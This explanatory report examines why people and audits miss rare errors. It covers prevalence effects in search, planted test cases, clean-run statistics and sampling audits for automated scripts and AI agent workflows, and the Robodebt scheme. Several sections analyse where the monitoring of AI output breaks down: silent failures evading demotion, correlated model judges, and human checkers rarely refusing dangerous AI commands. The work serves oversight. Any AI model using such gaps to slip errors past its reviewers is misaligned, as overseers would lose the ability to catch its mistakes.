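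Flags make the reviewer's job easier by raising the prevalence of exceptions from one in 5,000 to one in 126. The table probably exaggerates this benefit, because flagged ordinary claims are likely to be harder to tell from exceptions than other ordinary claims are.

Doubling the sensitivity raises the number of rare cases found from 3 to 17, with slightly fewer false alarms. More effort alone is unlikely to double it, but better evidence might, such as the original document shown beside the extracted text.

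### How far people shift

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares people's performance when targets were present in about half of the trials with their performance when targets were rare. Rare targets were present in 1% to 30% of trials, but in most comparisons the rate was between 2% and 5%.

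People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their threshold for reporting one shifted by an average of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) on a standardised scale where researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, with an interval that included zero. It therefore seems that people can usually still tell a rare target from everything else but want more evidence before they report one.

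The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation. They identified about 140 eligible comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half. Even so, they expect a future study to find a shift in the same direction, anywhere from 0.10 to 3.50. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

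The shift was larger by 0.97 when researchers told people after each trial whether they had been right, although the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the feedback in such a task confirms that there was nothing to find. Summaries after each block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence for that came from a single publication.

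Claims reviewers are rarely told after each case whether they were right, so the laboratory results may overstate how many exceptions they miss. The results are also a reason not to introduce that kind of feedback for ordinary cases, because a reviewer who sees "Correct, no error" 125 times in a row comes to believe there is no point in looking.

People miss rare targets both because their threshold is high and because they give up sooner, before they have looked everywhere. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students. Without any help, the students missed 32% of the targets. In a little over half of those misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but didn't report it. A claims reviewer can likewise miss a problem on page nine by closing the file before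 reaching it or by reading the page without objecting.

### When rarity has the opposite effect

Rarity can also lead people to count more things as cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect or paid them to resist it.

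Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that people judging such dots widened the category when they got no feedback, but became more reluctant to use the category when they got feedback, as in the search experiments.

But people don't always widen a category when they get no feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. When cancerous cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them with feedback, but neither shifted significantly without it. In a similar study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) found that people widened the category only weakly without feedback.

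It is hard to say which effect would be stronger in a claims department. Reviewing a claim is more like judging whether a request is unethical than finding a tool in a picture, and reviewers get little feedback, so they might start to query claims that are merely untidy. This would add false alarms and might catch a few borderline exceptions, but it wouldn't catch a claim whose problem is on a page the reviewer didn't read.

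The experiments described so far on people checking AI output don't settle this either. In the studies by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues, about a third of the cases contained a silent defect or a wrong suggestion, so errors were too common to test what happens when they are rare.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes closer, since such commands made up at most about 2% of what testers saw if they had already answered 50 or more requests. But Anthropic didn't compare rare dangerous commands with frequent ones, so it isn't clear how much rarity contributed to these testers' low refusal rate.

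### Rare kinds of exception

Some kinds of exception are rare even when exceptions in general are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs studied such rare kinds using data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

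Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* draws on millions of searches by game players, far more than any laboratory could run. Players may have missed the rarest items more often partly because they had few chances to learn what those items looked like. A claims reviewer has the same problem with a type of exception that comes up twice a year.

An experiment summarised in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) shows that frequent targets don't necessarily make up for the rarity of others. When people searched for any kind of tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But when they searched for guns and water bottles, having a bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, often catching wrong dates of birth may not help a reviewer notice a withdrawn clause.

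### Planted test cases

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the prevalence effect, mostly without success. Peltier and Becker (2017) list several failures in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including making people respond more slowly and showing them half of the picture at a time. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet didn't help either. The evidence on having two people search is mixed. In one study, the two tended to miss the same targets, but a later study found a benefit.

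Adding cases known to contain a target has worked better. In another experiment that Chen and Howe summarise, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted this search with ten short blocks in which half of the images contained a target and people got feedback. People then missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But they raised more false alarms, so the extra blocks lowered their threshold for reporting a target without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects. The effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen images.

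Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by adding test cases throughout. Their participants looked for blurry discs meant to resemble tumours, which were present in 4% of the images. The added images all contained a target, raising the prevalence to 44%. The researchers told participants about these images because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. This method gave more hits and more false alarms than having two people read each image, which took about as much work. Sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell images with targets from those without, stayed about the same, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

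An organisation may still want a lower threshold if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Achieving one could also take fairly little extra work. To raise the prevalence of errors among the 2,016 alarms from 0.8% to 10%, the insurer would have to plant about 206 errors, which would add about a tenth to the reviewers' work.

Misleading people about their performance can also change the threshold. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) found in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that people reported targets more often when the number they had missed was exaggerated. Reviewers who found out that their employer had done this would probably stop trusting it. Planted cases raise the actual number of errors, so nobody has to lie about it.

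### Planted cases help with the errors they resemble

Becker and colleagues ran four experiments to find out how closely a planted target has to match the real one. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback made students better at finding the T in the ordinary trials. About half the students got the extra trials spread throughout, always with a T. The others got them in a single block, half of them with a T, and improved by about as much.

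In the second experiment, 160 students had to find either a T or an O. The extra trials contained the two letters in different proportions:

- When every extra trial contained the same letter, students improved most on that letter and not at all on the other one.
- With an 80/20 split, they improved clearly on the frequent letter and only slightly on the other.
- With an even split, they improved on both.

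The fourth experiment, with 81 students, repeated the 80/20 split. With extra trials, students found the frequently planted letter 78.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% without them. They found the rarely planted letter 69.9% of the time with extra trials and 66.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra trials helped even without feedback, so much of the benefit probably came from making the target seem more common.

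Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests why the benefit was so narrow. With extra trials, students looked first at items that resembled the frequently planted letter. When the extra trials mostly contained an O, for example, they checked the Qs before the Ls. But they didn't search more thoroughly, as they looked at about 17 of the 24 items before giving up, with or without extra trials.

Unlike the people in Chen and Howe's study, the students didn't raise more false alarms, so the extra trials may have improved their sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare in every condition that the experiments couldn't measure sensitivity properly. Letters on a plain background are also much simpler than luggage or insurance claims. Becker and colleagues think a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prompt people to look for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this.

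Airports have used planted cases for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it immediately learns that it was a test. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require this, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Some evidence suggests that threat image projection improves detection as well as measuring it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system but not at others. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from the rest in other ways. The performance data are also classified, so outsiders can't check how much the choice of planted images matters.

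### Exceptions nobody thought to plant

Planted errors, like the tests that developers write for a script, cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. If nobody realises that the conversion software drops strikethrough, reviewers will get no practice at looking for struck-out clauses. So planted errors help least with the exceptions that the script's developers also failed to foresee.

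They can also make reviewers look better than they are. Suppose that ten of the 20 exceptions belong to types that the insurer has thought of and ten do not, and that reviewers who examine all 20 recognise 60% of each. Planted tests then raise the rate for the familiar types to 80%:

| | Missed before | Missed after | What the planted tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% recognised |
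| Types nobody planted | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Nothing |

The insurer would report a recognition rate of 80%, although the true rate is 70%. The gap could be wider if practice with familiar errors drew attention away from unfamiliar ones. Students in Becker's second experiment did slightly worse on the letter that never appeared in the extra trials, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

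An organisation can widen the range of planted errors by getting them from people who didn't write the script. The players in Beat the Machine, for instance, found types of error that ordinary testing had missed. Each type could become a planted case, though it would usually be better to correct the script first.

Choosing reviewers carefully may also help. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that those who did well when half of the trials contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% did (a correlation of 0.67). An employer could therefore learn a good deal about a reviewer from a short test with many errors, instead of waiting months for enough rare errors to appear. But both tests in the study used the same target, so they don't show who would notice an unfamiliar kind of error.

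Another option is to ask the reviewer a different question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the prevalence effect by having people pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This method would be impractical at an airport, because every bag would produce a suspect item. When other researchers added a second step, in which the same people decided whether their chosen item was a target, the prevalence effect returned.

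This might suit claims better than luggage. A reviewer could take the 2,016 alarms in batches of ten and send the most doubtful claim in each batch to a colleague, about 202 claims in all. If the first reviewer chose well, up to 8% of those claims would be exceptions, ten times the rate among all the alarms. Nobody seems to have tested this on documents. The reviewer would also still need the original policy to have any chance of picking the claim with the struck-out clause.

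## What clean records and audit samples can show

Reviewers don't see the cases that a procedure passes without a flag, so they can't recognise exceptions among them. For these cases, an organisation has to rely on the procedure's past record or check a sample. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that uses past records to decide when code can replace an AI agent.

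The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in a cloud network. It deals with each type of incident in one of three ways:

| Type of workflow | What the language model does | Tokens per run | Share of runs after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-orchestrated | Investigates freely within set limits, but needs a person's approval to change anything | 10,000–50,000 | About 25% |
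| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies information at certain steps of a fixed sequence | 1,000–5,000 | About 30% |
| Deterministic | Nothing, because ordinary code does all the work | 0 | About 45% |

An agent first handles each new type of incident, and the system records each step it takes. The code therefore comes from runs that have already succeeded, whereas in *Compiled AI* a model wrote the code from a specification.

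A workflow can become hybrid after at least 10 successful runs if at least 90% of its runs followed the same sequence of actions, with no safety violations and no recent override by a person. It can become deterministic after at least 50 successful hybrid runs if the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent, the code covers every input variation seen so far, and a person reviews the logic. At both stages, the new version must also pass tests that the system generates from successful runs.

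At launch, practically every run used an agent. Eight months later, 45% of runs were deterministic. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so the total cost must have fallen by about 40% or more. These are one organisation's own figures, reported by an employee, and they don't come from a controlled comparison.

Malik also claims that safety never falls as a workflow moves towards fixed code. The claim rests on four properties. All three types of workflow leave a full record. Reproducibility rises from about 50% to 100%. People can check in advance how much damage the code could do, instead of having to stop a bad action as it happens. Compliance no longer depends on someone being there to approve each change.

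These four properties are real advantages, but none of them measures whether the workflow does the right thing. Code can be reproducible and still mishandle an unusual incident in the same way every time. Across the whole platform, unnecessary repairs stayed below 5% and had no impact that customers could see, but the paper gives no error rate for the deterministic workflows alone.

### What fifty clean runs rule out

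Let $p$ be the share of cases that a workflow gets wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 50 runs, this chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

At 95% confidence, 50 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%. A workflow that gets one case in 100 wrong still has a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without an error. The 10 runs needed for hybrid status rule out only rates above 26%.

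Now suppose that a workflow fails only on an exception that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The chance that the exception doesn't appear in 50 runs is

$$0.999^{50} \approx 95\%$$

The clean record is almost as likely with this fault as without it. Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more clean runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
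| 0.02% (the script in the worked example) | About 15,000 |

Each figure is the smallest $n$ for which $(1-p)^n$ is at most 5%. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs, so 3,000 clean runs rule out rates above about 0.1%.

Applying this limit can change a conclusion substantially. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* describes a search for liver cancer markers among RNA features absent from samples of normal tissue. With the limit applied, the number of candidates whose absence was well supported fell from 981 to 8. The others were so rare that the samples would probably have contained none anyway.

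Even the 5.8% assumes, among other things, that the runs are independent. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that invoices from one supplier may not be. If the 50 incidents involved five models of router, and all routers of the same model behaved identically, the record would count as only five independent runs and would rule out only failure rates above 45%.

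Another assumption is that the number of runs was fixed in advance. A workflow that fails 5% of the time will reach 50 clean runs in a row after about 240 runs on average, if it can start again after each failure. This matters at Microsoft, where a demoted workflow can regain its status after a series of clean runs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that remains valid however often a developer checks the results and whenever testing stops.

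The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. When a drug trial finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If an organisation's checks detect only one failure in five, 50 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 29%. If the checks can't detect a kind of failure at all, no number of clean runs is evidence against it.

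*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning written descriptions into a formal engineering language succeeded in all 604 cases, and correctly limits the claim to a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But a case counted as a success if the output passed a check against the language's rules, and the system revised its output in response to that check. The record therefore isn't evidence that the output matched what the user had in mind.

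### Tests and human review

Malik acknowledges that the system may promote a workflow too early if it has encountered too little variety, and relies on tests, human review and automatic demotion to limit the damage. The regression tests check that a new version still gives the same results as earlier ones, so they can show that the code handles past incidents as the agent did. But the system generates these tests from successful runs, so they won't include an exception that never occurred in those runs.

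*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) includes a small experiment that shows what can happen when code meets a situation missing from the runs it was built from. El Yadouni and Li had three recordings of an agent requesting money through the payment app Venmo. In two of them the agent found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends, and in the other it looked in the phone's contacts. They built a workflow from two of the recordings and tested it on the third, then repeated this for the other two pairs.

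When El Yadouni and Li left out the recording that used the phone's contacts, the workflow could search only the Venmo friends. The recipient wasn't among them, so the workflow stopped and sent no request. This case accounted for all six failures in the 21 tests. The failure was easy to notice and harmless because they required an exact match on the name. If the workflow had used the first search result instead, it could have asked the wrong person for money.

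They also found that the phone's contacts would have worked on all three occasions. Recordings show what an agent did, but not what else would have worked. (The experiment covers only one kind of task, and some of the code was written by hand.)

A person who reads the code can consider inputs that have never occurred, such as a missing page. In some cases it is even possible to prove that part of a program is correct, which greatly reduces the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a share $w$ of the cases, and the program fails on a share $p_R$ of those, the overall failure rate is

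$$w \times p_R$$

An insurer would need about 30,000 clean tests to show that its script gets fewer than 0.01% of claims wrong. If it can prove that the script is correct for 99% of claims, it only has to show a failure rate below 1% for the rest, which takes 299 clean tests.

A proof that the code is correct shows only that it follows its specification. Patient A, who had earlier had pancreatitis while taking the drug, got an approval that followed the rules exactly. Someone reading the code might ask why it has no field for earlier side effects, but only if they knew enough about the drug to think of it.

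### Why demotion misses silent failures

Microsoft's system automatically goes back to using a model if a deterministic workflow fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, so the code could no longer read it. The system made the workflow hybrid, which let the model interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the workflow became deterministic again.

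This worked because the failure was obvious. If the update had instead changed a reading from seconds to milliseconds, the code would have read the number without an error and acted on a value 1,000 times too large. Unless a test or later check caught the mistake, the run would have counted as another success.

The platform Malik describes in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) has checks that could catch some silent failures. After a repair, an agent compares the device with its expected state and watches for the problem to return. If something is wrong, the system reverses the repair. This suits a network because a router that still doesn't work will often show it, whereas an insurer gets no such signal after wrongly denying a claim.

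The platform also gives an agent less freedom if its failure rate for a type of incident exceeds a threshold, or if people often override it. An exception that occurs once in 1,000 cases would barely affect the failure rate, and people can't override a decision they never see. Malik says novel and very rare failures still require human expertise. The platform tries to detect them by how they differ from known patterns, so it won't catch exceptions that look ordinary.

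Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a safeguard that can take effect before a failure. Each piece of evidence would come with a list of the parts of the system it depends on, and would lapse when one of them changed. The firmware update would have immediately invalidated part of the clean record, whether or not the code could still read the output. Srivastava has not tested the proposal in practice, and it only works if someone records every relevant change.

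### What a random audit finds

An audit can find failures that nobody noticed at the time. Suppose that a script has passed 100,000 claims, including 20 exceptions that it didn't flag, and that auditors check 1,000 claims at random. Each exception has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of drawing at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

If auditors recognise 70% of the exceptions they see, the chance of recognising any is

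$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.70)^{20} \approx 13\%$$

Larger audits do better, but they soon become expensive. The table assumes $5 per check:

| Claims audited | Cost | Chance of drawing any exception | Chance of recognising any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | 18% | 13% |
| 5,000 | $25,000 | 64% | 51% |
| 13,900 | $69,500 | 95% | 87% |
| 19,900 | $99,500 | 99% | 95% |

A 95% chance of drawing just one of the 20 errors therefore costs more than the $40,000 that all 20 cost together.

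The audit may still be worthwhile if the script runs every month, since correcting a fault also prevents later errors. If the script makes 20 such errors a month, auditing 1,000 claims each month gives an 81% chance of recognising at least one within a year. The script will have made 240 errors by the end of that year, but once the insurer has found one, it can search for others of the same type.

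If the auditors find no errors in 1,000 claims, the insurer can conclude at 95% confidence that the script made no more than about 300 errors, or about 430 if auditors miss 30% of the errors in the claims they check. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence about rare exceptions but good evidence against a widespread fault. If a careless change to the script made 1% of its decisions wrong, the auditors would almost certainly find some of the errors.

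### Four ways to spend $5,000

An insurer can improve its chances by choosing which claims to audit. Suppose that the 20 exceptions are of three kinds:

- Eight involve an old type of policy that accounts for only 200 claims, and the script applies the wrong limit to it.
- Six have an odd combination of values and are among the 2,000 claims that a detector rates as most unusual.
- Six look ordinary because the software that converted the policy to plain text removed the line through a withdrawn clause.

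In stratified sampling, auditors divide the claims into groups and decide how many to check from each. They might check 50 claims under the old policy type and 950 others. In sampling by unusualness, they check more of the claims that a detector rates as unusual, for example 600 of the 2,000 most unusual and 400 others.

In a parallel run, a model decides a sample of the claims without seeing the script's answers, and people check the claims on which the two disagree. At the prices assumed in *Compiled AI*, a model could read 40,000 claims for about $860. If it disagreed with the script on 2% of the ordinary claims, people would have about 800 disagreements to check, bringing the total cost to about $4,900.

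The table shows the chance of finding at least one exception of each kind. It assumes that people see the original documents and recognise 70% of exceptions. The model recognises 80% of the first two kinds, but it reads the converted text, so it can't recognise the struck-out clauses.

| What the insurer checks | Old policy type (8) | Odd values (6) | Struck-out clause (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims at random | 5% | 4% | 4% |
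| 50 of the old type, 950 others | 79% | 4% | 4% |
| 600 of the most unusual, 400 others | 2% | 76% | 2% |
| 40,000 claims in a parallel run | 87% | 78% | 0% |

Stratified sampling works very well here because the insurer happened to divide the claims by policy type. If it had divided them by region, the old policy type would have been spread across the groups and the audit would have done little better than a random one. The records have no field for struck-out clauses, so the insurer can't group claims that way.

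Auditors who sample claims by how unusual they look don't have to guess which policy type is causing trouble. But they check fewer ordinary-looking claims, which halves the chance of finding a struck-out clause.

### Finding exceptions and estimating how many remain

A sample that is good for finding exceptions can be poor for estimating how common they are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested ways of using 200 human checks to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of exam questions. With the questions grouped by the model's confidence, checking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while checking numbers proportional to group size gave 2.46. Checking equal numbers puts too many checks in small groups that barely affect the overall figure.

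A sample with equal numbers of each kind of item can be better for measuring how well a model or a person recognises errors. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 of each kind, missing one lowers it by only 2.5 points, but someone first has to identify 40 defects.

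To get an overall estimate from an uneven sample, auditors have to weight what they find. If a claim had a probability $\pi_i$ of being checked, an exception found there counts as $1/\pi_i$ exceptions:

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose that auditors find three exceptions among the 600 unusual claims they check and none among the 400 ordinary ones. The 600 are 30% of all unusual claims, so the estimate is $3 / 0.3 = 10$ exceptions. Without the weights, three exceptions in 1,000 checks would suggest 300. But the estimate of 10 is much less certain than it looks, because finding no exceptions in 400 ordinary claims is compatible with about 730 among all 98,000 ordinary claims.

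Choosing cases by a poor measure of unusualness can give a less accurate estimate than choosing them at random. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared several methods on six datasets. On a small set of breast cancer data, choosing 50 cases by a score derived from the model's output was 0.92 times as efficient as choosing them at random. Combining the score with stratified sampling raised the efficiency to 1.65 times that of random sampling. On images of handwritten digits, the combination was about nine times as efficient, so a random sample would have needed about nine times as many checks for the same precision.

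Checking the cases where a model is least certain often helps to find failures. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 13 ways of choosing cases on 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of uncertainty were good at finding failures early, while measures based on a model's internal representation of its input were more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied considerably between tasks and models. An insurer's script has no uncertainty to measure, so the insurer would need a separate model or detector.

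### What a parallel run can miss

A parallel run lets the insurer examine 40 times as many claims as a random audit for the same money, mostly because people check only the disagreements. If long files made reading a claim ten times as expensive, $5,000 would pay for about 16,000 claims instead of 40,000. That would still be much better than a random audit for finding the exceptions that the model can recognise.

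Only about one disagreement in 180 would be a real exception, so the prevalence effect may make the assumed 70% for people too optimistic.

A larger problem is that models don't miss exceptions at random. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a model's reliability as a judge is rarely the same across all cases. An average recognition rate of 80% could mean that the model always recognises some kinds of exception and never recognises others. If the same model wrote the script, it may have misunderstood a rule in the same way both times. The two answers would then agree, and nobody would check the claim.

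Li and colleagues therefore require every case to have some chance of a reliable check, whatever the model concludes. For the insurer, this means sending a random share of the agreements to people as well. If people confirm $D$ exceptions among the disagreements and find $A$ exceptions in a random share $\pi$ of the agreements, the estimated total in the sample is

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{A}{\pi}$$

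A 1% check of the roughly 39,000 claims on which the script and the model agree covers about 390. One exception among those would suggest about 100 in all, which would reveal a serious blind spot in the model. If people find none, there could still be about 300 exceptions that both the script and the model got wrong. The check would almost certainly miss the six struck-out clauses.

The model might detect the struck-out clauses if it read the original documents, but a parallel run on the converted text does not show that the conversion has lost anything.

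Li and colleagues used nearly 5,000 coding-agent sessions to test their approach to estimating the chance that the next session would contain a kind of failure not seen before. With reliable labels for every session, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. When a cheaper model labelled the sessions and the researchers corrected its results with random checks, they needed only 896 reliable labels but had to examine 8,943 sessions. Another method, which used reliable labels where the model was uncertain, needed 3,297 of them, so it didn't reduce the number of reliable labels required.

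Even the "reliable" labels in this experiment came from language models rather than people, so the experiment tests the statistics but not how well people would find failures. Coding agents also fail far more often than the insurer's script. Still, the results suggest that a cheap model can replace many human checks, as long as people still check some cases at random.

People can also concentrate their checks where the model is less reliable, but this may reduce the number of human reviews only modestly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates a reduction of up to 12.9% in an example where the model predicts human ratings very well for one group of cases and poorly for another.

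Li and colleagues point out that no sample can put an upper limit on the total harm if a single unseen failure could do unlimited damage. An insurer can limit some of that damage by capping what the script can pay on a claim without a person's approval. With a $10,000 cap, 300 undetected overpayments can cost at most $3 million. The cap doesn't protect people whose claims the script wrongly refuses.

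## When errors surface only through complaints

People whose claims a script wrongly refuses are better placed than an auditor to spot the error, because they know their own circumstances and nobody has to draw their case in a sample. But a complaint can correct a mistake only if the person finds out about the decision, sees that it is wrong and can contest it. To correct the procedure as well, the complaint has to reach someone who can change the rule.

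The losses at each step multiply. The worked example assumed that 10% of the remaining exceptions lead to a complaint. That would happen if 80% of the people affected read the letter, half of those realised that the decision was wrong, and a quarter of those went through with an appeal:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 10\%$$

In the example, this produces 1.6 complaints per run. If each has a 5% chance of reaching whoever maintains the script, a complaint leads to a correction about once in 12 runs. Until then, the script makes the same 20 mistakes every run.

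Whether a patient notices an error depends largely on what the letter contains. Patient C, whose BMI of 42 the model misread as 24, would spot the error at once if the letter gave the figure. If it states only that he doesn't meet the criteria, he has nothing to check. Patient D would need a list of the pages the insurer received. Patient B knows she can't take the cheaper drug, but might reasonably assume the insurer had considered this and refused anyway.

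### Errors that nobody reports

Patient A got an approval and has no reason to complain unless the drug causes harm again. People often don't notice an error in their favour, and those who do may keep quiet. WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024) covers an audit which found that Michigan's unemployment agency had set penalties too low and paid people who were dead. Complaints were unlikely to reveal either error.

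Harm to third parties is also hard to detect through complaints. If a licensing script wrongly passes a driver with a dangerous medical condition, the pedestrian he later hits never saw the decision and could not contest it.

An organisation that learns only from complaints may change its rules in the wrong direction. Suppose a script wrongly refuses ten claims and wrongly pays ten. Managers hear about one of the refusals and none of the payments, so they loosen the rule, which may cause more wrong payments that they won't hear about either. A random audit is as likely to find a wrong payment as a wrong refusal.

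### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The Australian government scheme commonly called Robodebt demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It began with pilots in 2015, and the government stopped using its central method in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it.

The government had compared tax records with declared earnings for years. According to the commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. The recipient now had to disprove the debt. If they didn't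 respond or couldn't explain the mismatch, the system spread the employer-reported income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the result.

An invented example shows what this does. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, during which she correctly reports no income. Her tax record shows $26,000, which the system turns into $1,000 for every fortnight of the year:

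$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the system finds an overpayment of

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 5{,}850$$

She owes nothing, but the demand is for $5,850, and the scheme could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earned about the same amount every fortnight. The procedure treated everyone else as an exception who had to come forward, although most recipients had irregular incomes. The Attorney-General's Department made this point in a summary of the commission's findings, later released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department that designed it had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those its staff calculated by hand. Averaging therefore failed in ordinary cases too, though the figure doesn't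 show how large the differences were.

Robodebt also made errors that were probably much rarer. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because two versions of an employer's name didn't match. It also treated some allowances wrongly. These errors are closer to the exceptions that a script normally misses, and a complaint about one would have been hard to pick out among so many about averaging.

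Recipients had trouble at every step of complaining:

- **Finding out.** The department wrote to postal addresses and online accounts that people might have stopped using years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact.
- **Seeing the mistake.** The first letter showed the employer's name and the total earnings for a period. Some people confirmed these details because they were correct, without any warning that the system would average the total and raise a debt.
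- **Contesting it.** People had to document earnings from up to five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

Some people needed help to get even that far. The department marked some files to show that the person was vulnerable, but for at least part of the scheme it offered help from staff only if the marker was current. The commission recommended that these markers no longer expire automatically.

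Contesting a debt didn't always stop its collection. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes a submission in which an adviser describes a client with a brain injury who kept getting calls about a debt while it was under review. Staff eventually said the computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it. This is one second-hand account, and it isn't clear that the debt came from Robodebt.

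The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them. The government had expected to save $4.8 billion, but it saved about $406 million and spent $971 million, a net loss of $565 million.

### What officials did with the warnings

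Some complaints reached a body that understood the fault. In March 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept averaging. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the commission that she had never read the ruling, as The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports.

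Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided a Robodebt case as a tribunal member, counts 220 rulings against the scheme at the tribunal's first level. He says the government appealed none of them because hearings at that level were private and an appeal would have made the rulings public (University of Sydney, 2023). Each person who won got relief from their own debt, but other recipients had no easy way to learn that the method was unlawful.

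In 2014, before the scheme started, in-house lawyers warned officials that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials first withheld the 2014 advice and then gave a false explanation of it. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully.

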